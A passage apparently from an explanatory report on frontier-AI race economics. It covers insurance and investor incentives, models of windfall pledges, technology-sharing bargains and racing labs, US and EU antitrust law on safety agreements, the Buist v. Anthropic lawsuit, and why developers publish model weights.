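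The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and executives who also cared about other people's losses would slow down sooner. But the firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and how fast the danger rises beyond it. Real developers disagree about both, and one that believes its models are safe has no reason to slow down.

### Have customers, insurers or investors rewarded safety?

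Anthropic grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026 than it had before, which thezvi attributes partly to the practical quality of its models, problems over data retention and an impressive competing model from OpenAI. This is one commentator's explanation of one quarter, and it is little evidence of how much customers value safety, though it suggests that they notice whether a product is useful.

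Publicity can make companies improve if their failures happen often enough to be counted. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. AI providers narrowed differences in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them, and injuries at US mines fell after the law required operators to include safety records in their reports to investors.

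#### Insurers

Insurers could charge careful developers lower premiums or refuse to cover careless ones. Some already run simulations to estimate how often a model makes errors before they insure it, which amounts to an audit, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. But Munich Re, which insures other insurers, covers AI errors only up to $50 million, while specialist insurers put the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars.

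The largest developers would buy billions of dollars of insurance if they could, but George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic concedes in its filing that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

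The insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said in that article that insurers could handle a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error. Since January 2026, standard forms for US liability policies have let insurers exclude injury and damage caused by generative AI, as National Law Review's *Client Alert* describes.

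A blanket exclusion gives a business no reason to choose a safer developer, because the business loses its cover whichever model it uses. The exclusions are optional for insurers, and Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes them. Hindustan Times reports a proposal by David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, that could put more pressure on executives personally. If staff had reported a safety problem internally, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover the company's directors and officers.

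#### Investors

US law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues used AI models to classify 9,001 AI incidents and the risks described in 18,229 filings by 328 companies that provide or use AI. For 1,901 of the incidents, they could compare the company's filings from before and after the incident. In half of these cases, the company disclosed that type of risk in neither period. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and attacks, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. Only 1% of incidents led the company to revise its warning to refer to the incident.

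These figures measure what companies disclose, not how investors behave, but they suggest that companies expect investors to care mainly about harms that also hurt the company. Share prices do react to some incidents, but Jiang and colleagues (cited by Allmendinger and colleagues) found a smaller reaction when the company had already disclosed the risk. A company may therefore be able to limit the fall in its share price by warning investors about the risk of an accident instead of preventing one.

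*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) tested whether investors demand higher returns from shares that are sensitive to news about AI risks. Shen used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 to track four kinds of risk. Only misinformation had a reliable effect on returns. The shares most sensitive to it earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the least sensitive, after adjustment for other known influences on returns. Shen attributes this mostly to uncertainty about AI policy. The articles did not yield a usable measure of news about AI system failures, so the study does not show whether investors charge unsafe developers more for capital.

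Anthropic's filing for its share offering devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", yet the company's expected value is above $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. Investors might have valued a safer company even more highly, so the price alone doesn't show that they ignored the danger. But shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and even those who have read about the risks may accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for a large expected profit.

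## The view that sharing capabilities or profits with rivals reduces the danger

A developer that expects to lose everything if a rival wins has a strong reason to cut its safety work. It has less reason to do so if it will receive part of the winnings or already has the rival's technology. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. Sharing corresponds to lower enmity, which raises the leader's safety for a given lead.

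Sharing profits lowers enmity and leaves the lead as it was. Sharing technology may also lower enmity, but it usually shortens the lead too.

### Promising to give away extreme profits

In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, mainly out of concern for fairness. AI developers who adopt it promise in advance to give a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to the race model and finds that it could also make the race safer.

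A firm values a donation equally whichever company wins and pays it, so the firms compete only for the profits that the winner keeps. The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *qw*), where *q* is the share of profits pledged and *w* measures how much a firm dislikes giving money away, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

Take two firms with an enmity of 0.4 and a lead of 0.2, and suppose *w* is 0.2:

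| | No pledge | Half the profits pledged |
|---|---|---|
| **Effective enmity** | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| **Leader's safety** | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **Leader's expected payoff** | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| **Follower's expected payoff** | 0.30 | 0.63 |

The leader still does better after giving away half its winnings, because sharing makes it much more likely to avoid a disaster that would leave it with nothing.

Firms have most reason to sign when the race is most dangerous. In the two-team race at full enmity, where the chance of disaster was 67%, both firms would pledge everything before knowing who was ahead, even if they valued a donated dollar at only 17 cents. The paper also finds that firms rarely want to withdraw once they know who is ahead. But a firm with a comfortable lead might. If it would have reached a safety level of 0.9 anyway, its expected payoff is 0.9 without the clause and 0.8 if it has pledged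 everything (with *w* still at 0.2).

The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to worry about giving away its profits while its rivals keep theirs. Enforcement is harder because, as the paper acknowledges, a company with extreme profits from AI might also have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A firm gives up little by signing while such profits seem remote, so its signature is weak evidence that it would pay.

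### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader could also persuade its follower to stop racing by offering it money or technology. Stafford and Trager (2022) compare the two options in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They model rival states, but companies could try a similar bargain.

In each period, both rivals decide whether to do research. Discoveries come at random and bring immediate benefits. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race and brings lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser. Research also occasionally causes accidents that hurt both sides.

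Under the deal, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, which keeps the gap between them constant. If the leader withholds technology or the follower starts researching, both race from then on. The follower gets tested technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to finish first. Fewer accidents happen because only one side is experimenting.

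#### Why cash payments can fail

A single payment doesn't work, because the follower can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments can also fail. If the leader pays in cash and keeps its discoveries to itself, the gap grows until the follower would give up anyway, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The follower can foresee this and would resume the race while it still had a chance. The leader would expect that and stop paying even earlier, and by the same reasoning the deal never starts.

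When the leader gives the follower technology instead of cash, the follower stays close enough to be a threat, so the leader has a reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager find that technology has this advantage when discoveries are frequent but transformative AI is still far off, and that in other conditions cash works and technology doesn't.

#### Why the gap may need to be neither too small nor too large

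In one of the draft's examples, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the follower prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of winning. If it is three or more ahead, the leader prefers to race because the follower is unlikely to catch up. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". High stakes make the deal easier to reach. If losing the race is only a quarter as bad, the leader isn't worried enough to share, whatever the size of its lead.

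The gap matters in this way only when the near-term benefits of AI are moderate. If the benefits are small, a follower that is far enough behind will accept a deal or drop out on its own. If they are very large compared with the harm from accidents, both sides race regardless of the gap. AI companies may well be in this last situation, because they already earn large revenues from models that fall well short of transformative AI.

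The deal doesn't require perfect monitoring. A follower that could research in secret may still choose not to if transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely. If the follower can't observe the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand over technology on a fixed schedule instead.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty meant only to stop the spread of weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, and the final version promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries are now able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Their draft paper also cites studies in which countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of these studies found that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons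 programme. An AI developer would find it harder to share only harmless technology, because the same general-purpose model can have both harmless and dangerous uses, whereas a reactor is at least a different object from a warhead.

### How much a race speeds up development

Under a more radical form of sharing, every developer would publish all its findings at once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* examines what this would do during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

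Each lab in the model divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Computing power doubles every six months, and safety research always gets 5% of it. More capable models are more dangerous, and each step towards a stronger model is dangerous too, but safety knowledge reduces both dangers. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later capability level by 64%. A lab that slows down therefore reaches each level with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger at that level.

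Labs have two reasons to finish early. Money is worth more the sooner it arrives, and a head start improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

Gan takes the starting figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, three labs each put half their computing power into capability research, the takeoff takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan sets the reward for a head start at the level that would make the labs choose this pace, so the 18 months is an assumption. Gan then calculates that if the same labs followed a common rule that maximized their joint value, the takeoff would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

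The difference comes from how much safety a lab demands in return for a month's delay. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole takeoff) by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate. A racing lab accepts it only if the reduction is at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of labs (3), *r* is the discount rate (0.25%), *κ* is the strength of the reward for a month's head start (0.075), and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). The total is about 8.3 percentage points:

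- 0.25 points for receiving the money later.
- 0.5 points for the hazard externality. Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so it needs three times the reduction to be persuaded.
- 7.5 points for the contest, meaning the chance to take the prize from the other labs.

Gan removes the contest and the hazard externality one at a time to see how much each contributes:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
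|---|---|---|---|
| **Labs race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Hazard externality removed** | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| **Contest removed** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Both removed (common rule)** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers it by 63 points, so the contest seems to explain 91% of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first leaves only 39% for the contest to explain. The order matters because each cause strengthens the other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger is also more willing to take risks for the prize. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

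These percentages depend heavily on the assumed pace of the race, since Gan chose the strength of the contest to match that pace. The common rule would also nearly halt capability research. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%. A lab that adopted the slow pace alone would achieve much less. Its rivals would still spend 35% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%.

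### Why immediate publication would slow every lab

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would build on the same knowledge. A lab that did more research would bring the end of the takeoff forward equally for itself and its rivals, so it would gain no head start and the labs would no longer be in a race.

Sharing the frontier would also remove the hazard externality. With separate frontiers, a lab gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only a third of the danger. With a shared frontier, its research has only a third of the effect on everyone's timing and a third of the effect on everyone's danger. The lab then weighs speed against danger as it would under the common rule, and all the labs slow to the 69-month pace.

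This seems to contradict the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team takes no safety precautions if its closest rival is equally capable. But equally capable teams can still cut precautions to get ahead, whereas labs that immediately publish everything can never get ahead. A single transfer of technology could therefore make a race more dangerous, even if permanent and complete publication would end it.

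Gan lists three ways real publication falls short of this ideal. A delay before release gives the publishing lab a head start, some research stays private, and findings reach foreign rivals, which are not in the model. In the model, every lab also has the same computing power, but in practice a lab with more chips could use the same published findings to build a stronger AI system. Open-weight releases fall further short, because a developer can publish one trained system while keeping its research on the next one secret.

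#### Why the White House Accord does not slow the race

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They agreed to internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so in Gan's model a lab gains as much from a head start as before and the race doesn't slow. Turning these four commitments into law would not reduce that gain.

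Audits could still make AI safer by getting labs to do more safety work, but the labs would race harder in response. In the model, if every lab had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same share for safety. The model probably exaggerates how much harder labs would race, because it ignores revenue from customers, so racing labs lose nothing by leaving no computing power to serve them.

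### A broker that charges for the added danger

Rivals could also pool some resources through a broker. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes one that matches labs with complementary computing power, data and research findings. Pooling helps both labs build AGI sooner, which leaves less time for safety research and raises the expected damage. The broker therefore charges them a fee equal to that extra damage, known as a Pigouvian tax, and spends it on alignment research.

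The aim is to close what Kapelko, following an earlier model by Tan, calls the "suicide region". This is the range of values for AGI at which firms race to deploy it even though they expect to lose money once they count the risk of catastrophe. Let *I* be the cost of developing AGI, *S* the follower's share of its value, and *D* the damage a catastrophe would do to each firm. The region exists if

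chance of catastrophe × *D* > *I·S*/(1 − 2*S*).

Suppose development costs $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost each firm $1 trillion. If the follower gets a quarter of the value, the region where firms race at a loss exists whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 5%. If the follower gets 40%, that threshold rises to 20%. Sharing the winnings more evenly therefore makes firms less likely to race at a loss. The broker instead pays for research that lowers the chance of catastrophe.

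Participation is voluntary, which limits what the broker can charge. If a deal added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost society $5 trillion, the fee would have to be $5 billion. The labs would pay it only if they gained more than that from pooling and if arranging the deal themselves would cost more. Kapelko expects direct deals to be expensive, because labs have to find compatible resources, agree on intellectual property and check that each side complies. The broker could also exclude labs that went around it from future deals.

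The proposal fails if the alignment research also speeds up capabilities too much. Beyond a critical level of this overlap, no number of deals lets safety research win the race against capabilities. In a stricter version of the model, even a small overlap does more harm than good with enough deals. Kapelko would fund only projects that score low on the measure of overlap from *Safetywashing*, but concedes that researchers still dispute how to judge some safety work, such as studying a model's inner workings.

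### When sharing makes a race more dangerous

Published capabilities also reach developers that take few precautions. In Polborn's model, the least careful firm alone determines the danger, so one reckless recipient could cancel out the caution of all the others.

Even careful developers may do less safety work if other companies' models can also cause a disaster. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, extend the race model to include harm from the loser's AI. Each firm's precautions then lower its own chance of winning but control only part of the risk. For two firms at full enmity that don't know how capable they are, the chance of disaster under their formula rises from 50% to 75% if the danger depends equally on both firms' precautions. Sharing could cause this shift by giving the losers models powerful enough to be dangerous.

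Helping a follower catch up can also remove its reason to wait before using a risky technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models technology races between states, finds that a follower sometimes uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. This happens when the rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable. A leader that shared its technology under those conditions might cause the deployment it wanted to prevent.

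Sharing can also show rivals how capable each of them is, which has two opposing effects, according to Emery and colleagues. Rivals compete less if they discover they are far apart, because cutting safety is unlikely to change who wins, but they cut their precautions to get ahead if they discover they are close. Armstrong and colleagues found that the second effect often dominates, but they assumed that the slightest advantage decides the race. Emery and colleagues let luck play a part. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.9, revealing everyone's capabilities makes the race more dangerous than if each firm knows only its own, but only when a performance lead of 0.1 gives the leader odds of winning better than about 1.8 to 1, on a scale where complete safety lowers performance by 1. If a small lead matters less than that, revealing capabilities makes the race safer. The published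 version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), reports the same two effects.

A developer can avoid narrowing the lead by helping the leader instead of the followers. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to assist it instead. This would typically happen once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

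In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is 0.1 ahead of the second team and 0.3 ahead of the third, with an enmity of 0.4, raises its safety from 0.25 to 0.75 if the second team drops out. In Gan's model, going from three racing labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. But OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough and then give up the race without any promised compensation, whereas the follower in Stafford and Trager's bargain receives technology in return.

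## The view that safety cooperation serves the market leaders, and what competition law allows

The common rule in Gan's model works much like a cartel, whose members stop competing and choose the output that maximizes their combined profit. The lower risk of catastrophe may well be worth the slower pace, but customers have no say in the rule and would wait more than four years longer for the most capable systems.

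Some critics suspect that safety agreements would benefit market leaders and harm customers and smaller firms. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have questioned whether an exemption from antitrust law (the US term for competition law) would strengthen the largest developers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse", but also proposes a way to structure safety talks.

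### How a slowdown could pay without making anyone safer

Suppose two leading developers each earn $30 billion a year from customers and spend $20 billion a year training better models. Much of this spending only keeps each of them level with the other. If both halve it, neither loses customers and each makes $10 billion more. If only one halves it, the other takes $15 billion of its revenue. One firm's yearly profit is then:

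| | Rival halves training | Rival keeps spending |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm halves training** | $20 billion | $5 billion |
| **Firm keeps spending** | $25 billion | $10 billion |

These invented figures produce the same prisoner's dilemma as the choice between waiting and releasing early, even though nothing in this example is dangerous. Both firms would gain from an agreement to slow down, and each would be tempted to break it. So a developer that says it will slow down only if its rivals do may be worried about safety or may want higher profits. Either way, customers pay the same subscription for models that improve more slowly, which is much like a price rise.

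A joint safety standard could also shut out smaller firms, because tests cost roughly the same however much a company sells. If testing a model costs $50 million, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1% of it on testing, while one with $200 million spends 25%.

These two complaints are in tension, because a slowdown that binds only the leaders gives smaller developers time to catch up. Leaders who wanted higher profits would therefore need newcomers to slow down too, for instance through a release standard that regulators or large customers demanded of everyone. *China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, raised the problem of exclusion after Amodei called in September 2026 for developers in democratic countries to coordinate. It described the plan as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic,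 OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. China has its own interest in the matter, since Amodei also hoped to widen the American lead.

### What US law prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", which the Supreme Court takes to mean unreasonable restraints. A developer that delays its own model without any agreement with a rival does not violate it. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) uses OpenAI's charter to show how hard it can be to tell a unilateral decision from an agreement. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI and to start assisting it. The promise to stop competing might count as a unilateral decision, but the rival would presumably have to consent to the assistance. The two companies would then have an agreement that might restrict output.

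Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, meaning a plaintiff does not have to prove that they harmed competition and a defendant cannot excuse them by pointing to benefits. The law firm Holland & Knight lists price fixing, dividing up markets, rigging bids and restricting output in this category. Courts assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against the harm.

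Even under the rule of reason, a safety argument may fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors argue that competition itself is unreasonable. A developer could still argue that joint testing improves its products or gives customers useful information, since both benefit competition. It would have much more trouble arguing that competition in AI is too dangerous to allow.

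The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and a defendant that loses pays actual damages instead of triple damages. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety projects could qualify, because the Act covers experiments, prototype tests and exchanges of research information. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a joint delay.

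Companies also lost a source of advice in December 2024, when the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These had included "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to harm competition. The agencies said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal, and Felstead suggested in March 2026 that the FTC might be willing to write new guidelines. Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on AI in November. A company can still submit a specific plan to the Department of Justice for a business review, in which the department explains how it would apply the law.

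#### European Union law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include agreements to limit "technical development". An agreement among AI developers to slow down could fit that description closely. However, Article 101 permits an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress if consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, every restriction is indispensable and substantial competition remains. Developers would therefore have to show that they could not make their models equally safe without the joint delay. Joint research would be easier to defend. Felstead quotes the European Union's view that such cooperation is most useful when the parties "contribute complementary skills, assets or activities".

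### Threat warnings, testing standards and delays

Developers take the least legal risk when they warn one another about attacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts exchanges of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law, which would probably cover a warning about hackers trying to steal a model's weights. It is less clear whether the exemption covers research into a model that deceives its developers, and Felstead recommends an explicit exemption for risks from frontier AI. Developers would take more legal risk if they used the warnings to agree on which customers to refuse, because that could be an illegal boycott.

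A common testing standard is riskier, but how much riskier depends on what happens when a model fails. If developers agree only on how to run a test and publish the results, each can still release its model whenever it likes, and the standard may even strengthen competition by letting customers compare models. But if they agree not to release any model that fails, the standard restricts output. Amodei's proposal could include checkpoints that work this way, according to Holland & Knight. For example, a model that can break into software by itself at a certain success rate might need an alignment certificate before its developer could deploy it or develop it further.

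Of the three measures, an agreed delay is the hardest to defend legally. Under one scheme that Felstead describes, a developer whose model fails a safety threshold would notify its competitors, and all of them would pause that type of development until they had dealt with the risk. This may be the most useful of the three for safety, but a court could easily treat it as an output restriction. Holland & Knight advises that a court would view an agreement to slow capability development together very differently from one to fund joint safety research while each company sets its own timelines. The research agreement is legally safer because it leaves out the slowdown, but for the same reason it would do little to end a race.

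Felstead proposes amending the research act to allow output restrictions that are demonstrably linked to reducing risk. The process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review.

### The Schiff–Banks exemption

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks filed a broader proposal on 13 July 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Its text in the Congressional Record covers AI that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or launch cyberattacks, disrupt critical infrastructure, escape human oversight, or improve itself in ways that make those outcomes likely. It also covers the theft or use of AI by certain foreign adversaries.

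Under the amendment's exemption, companies could exchange information or assistance in good faith to deal with these risks. They could also coordinate delays or limits on the training, testing, release or use of AI, provided they first told the attorney general in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict. They would not have to wait for approval.

Companies would still have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose. "Exclusively" means that only an insubstantial part of what they shared could serve another purpose. This could exclude alignment methods that also improve the product, such as training on people's ratings.

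The amendment offers less protection against cartels when companies agree on delays than when they exchange information. It bars companies from using the exemption for information exchange to fix prices, divide markets or organize boycotts, but it does not repeat these limits for agreed delays. A company would still have to show that reducing risk was its exclusive purpose, so an open price-fixing scheme would fail. A delay that also protected the leaders' profits would be harder to judge. Smaller rivals might not know about it, because the amendment exempts the notices from disclosure.

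It is unclear whether the defence bill includes the exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow version earlier in the year, but also described this as an attempt. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported a push for stricter chip export controls in the year-end defence bill, which suggests that Congress had not yet finished the bill. If so, the bill had not yet brought any exemption into force.

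### Anthropic asks for a waiver and OpenAI says it need not wait

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between AI developers or at least issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin giving the public confidence in the safety of its models.

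The two statements conflict less than they seem to. The kinds of coordination that Amodei wrote would be "legally challenging" were the ones that would slow development most. Altman was talking about getting started, much of which needs no agreement between competitors. Anthropic had already committed on its own to admitting outside evaluators, and Holland & Knight notes that this step raises no problem of competitor coordination. Altman's position is reasonable for evaluators, joint tests and threat warnings, but Amodei's caution is better founded if developers want to agree on limits to computing power or training runs.

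### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers across the United States. They allege that the four companies broke section 1 by agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and that this reduces the value of the subscriptions. They are asking a federal court in California for triple damages and an injunction.

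Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs do not claim the safety concerns are fake. According to Tom's Hardware, they accept that development needs to slow but object to competitors arranging it privately. They argue that companies may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case.

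The plaintiffs' evidence consists almost entirely of public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' supportive responses as acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies understood the legal risk, and the companies' decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

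The case has several weak points:

- Public support for an idea is not necessarily an agreement. Nothing in the statements described by Stan or CBS News sets a speed limit, a date or a penalty. The plaintiffs have no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings.
- The plaintiffs date the coordination to July, according to Tom's Hardware, when the statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared. But employees signed that statement, not companies.
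- US law generally allows competitors to lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. Amodei's call for government help may be protected for this reason.
- Subscribers would need to show that they received a worse service than they would have without the alleged agreement. A company that delayed a model after its own safety tests might have done so anyway.

Lehane's confirmation is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, because it points to private talks as well as public ones. Its value depends on what the companies discussed. Exchanging test methods would be much easier to defend than agreeing on when to train the next model.

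The companies could argue that they never committed to a joint slowdown. That argument might win the case, but it would weaken any assurance their statements gave to rivals and the public. As of September 2026, the case had not moved past the complaint, so no court had decided whether an agreement existed.

### Does the fear of liability stop useful cooperation?

Felstead argues that companies may avoid safety cooperation even when they would probably win in court. Suppose a court found that a safety agreement had reduced the value of 20 million subscriptions by $5 a month for a year. The damages would be $1.2 billion, which would be tripled to $3.6 billion. A 5% chance of losing would cost the companies $180 million on average, before legal fees. They would bear all of this cost, but most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe would go to other people, so a fairly small legal risk could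 deter worthwhile cooperation.

There is little direct evidence that competition law has deterred safety cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only models that were already public, which Felstead suggests may reflect a fear of regulators. They might also have wanted to keep unreleased products from a competitor, regardless of the law. Lehane says the 2026 talks went ahead for weeks without a waiver. The lawsuit does give companies a new reason for caution, especially since the plaintiffs cite a request for legal permission as evidence of guilt.

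Opponents of an exemption reply that narrow safety cooperation is already lawful. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of antitrust experts considered whether developers that agree to slow the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that existing law is adequate but agency guidance would help. One expert warned that industries have long justified anticompetitive standards as safety measures. Another wanted the government to regulate AI in advance because the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to prevent harm.

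The Chamber is a business lobby, and it chose and summarized the answers, so they are not a survey of the profession. The experts' preference for guidance makes more sense for testing and information-sharing than for an agreed delay. Guidance can explain how an agency would apply the law, but it does not bind courts or stop customers from suing. One panellist doubted that the law lets agencies or courts weigh safety against lost competition. If a delay is necessary, a law requiring it would avoid most of this difficulty, because each developer would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.

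### How to tell a safety agreement from a cartel

Prices alone would not show whether a delay was sincere. Even a sincere delay keeps better models off the market, so customers might pay more for the models that remain. The developers' profits could also rise, at least for a time, even if none of them wanted that.

How the companies use the money they save is more informative. In the invented example above, two firms each cut their training costs by $10 billion. If they spent most of it on safety research or security, they would gain little from slowing down except a lower risk of disaster. If they kept it as profit while their safety budgets stayed the same, the critics' explanation would look much stronger. An outside auditor could check how each company divided its computing power between safety and new capabilities, though the overlap between the two would leave some room for argument.

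A safety agreement should name a particular danger, apply only to models that might pose it, and end once the developers have dealt with it. A pause on models that can carry out cyberattacks by themselves could still let companies cut prices or make existing models faster. Smaller developers should be able to join, and those whose models fall well below the dangerous level should not have to pay for the same tests. An agreement that covered every new model, had no end date and left enforcement to the market leaders would be much harder to explain as a safety measure.

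Internal records could settle some cases. If engineers had reported a dangerous test result before the delay, their reports would support the companies' account. The critics' account would be supported by sales forecasts showing how much each company could save if the others also slowed down. The plaintiffs in *Buist* have neither kind of record, but they could request them if a judge allowed the case to proceed. Companies that wanted to be believed could give the same information to a regulator before making any agreement.

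## Why developers give or deny competitors access to their models

A developer can decide alone whether to publish a model, sell it to a rival or cut that rival off. If profit drives these decisions, developers would give away models they don't expect to sell, and would supply a competitor as long as doing so earns more than it costs them in lost business. Most of their decisions between 2023 and 2026 fit that prediction. But there was often also a safety reason for the same decision, which makes the motive hard to identify.

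### Why companies publish weights

Training a large model is expensive, and a company that publishes the weights lets competitors use the model for free. The company can still profit if it sells something else that the model makes more valuable. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang et al., 2025) notes that Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges businesses to run them on its cloud service. Meta earns its money mainly from advertising, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2024 that publishing the weights of its Llama models "doesn’t undercut our revenue" the way it would for companies that sell access to their models (Fortune, 2025).

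Published weights also attract outside developers. By August 2026 they had posted more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, which hosts models for download. Alibaba didn't pay for that work, and many programmers now know its models. If enough people build on one company's technology, suppliers start to design products around it. In a July 2024 letter about open-source AI, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had saved billions of dollars after it published its server and data-centre designs and suppliers adopted them as a standard. In August 2026 he wrote that American open models should be the best in the world, and Fortune (2026) described his campaign as a battle against Chinese rivals.

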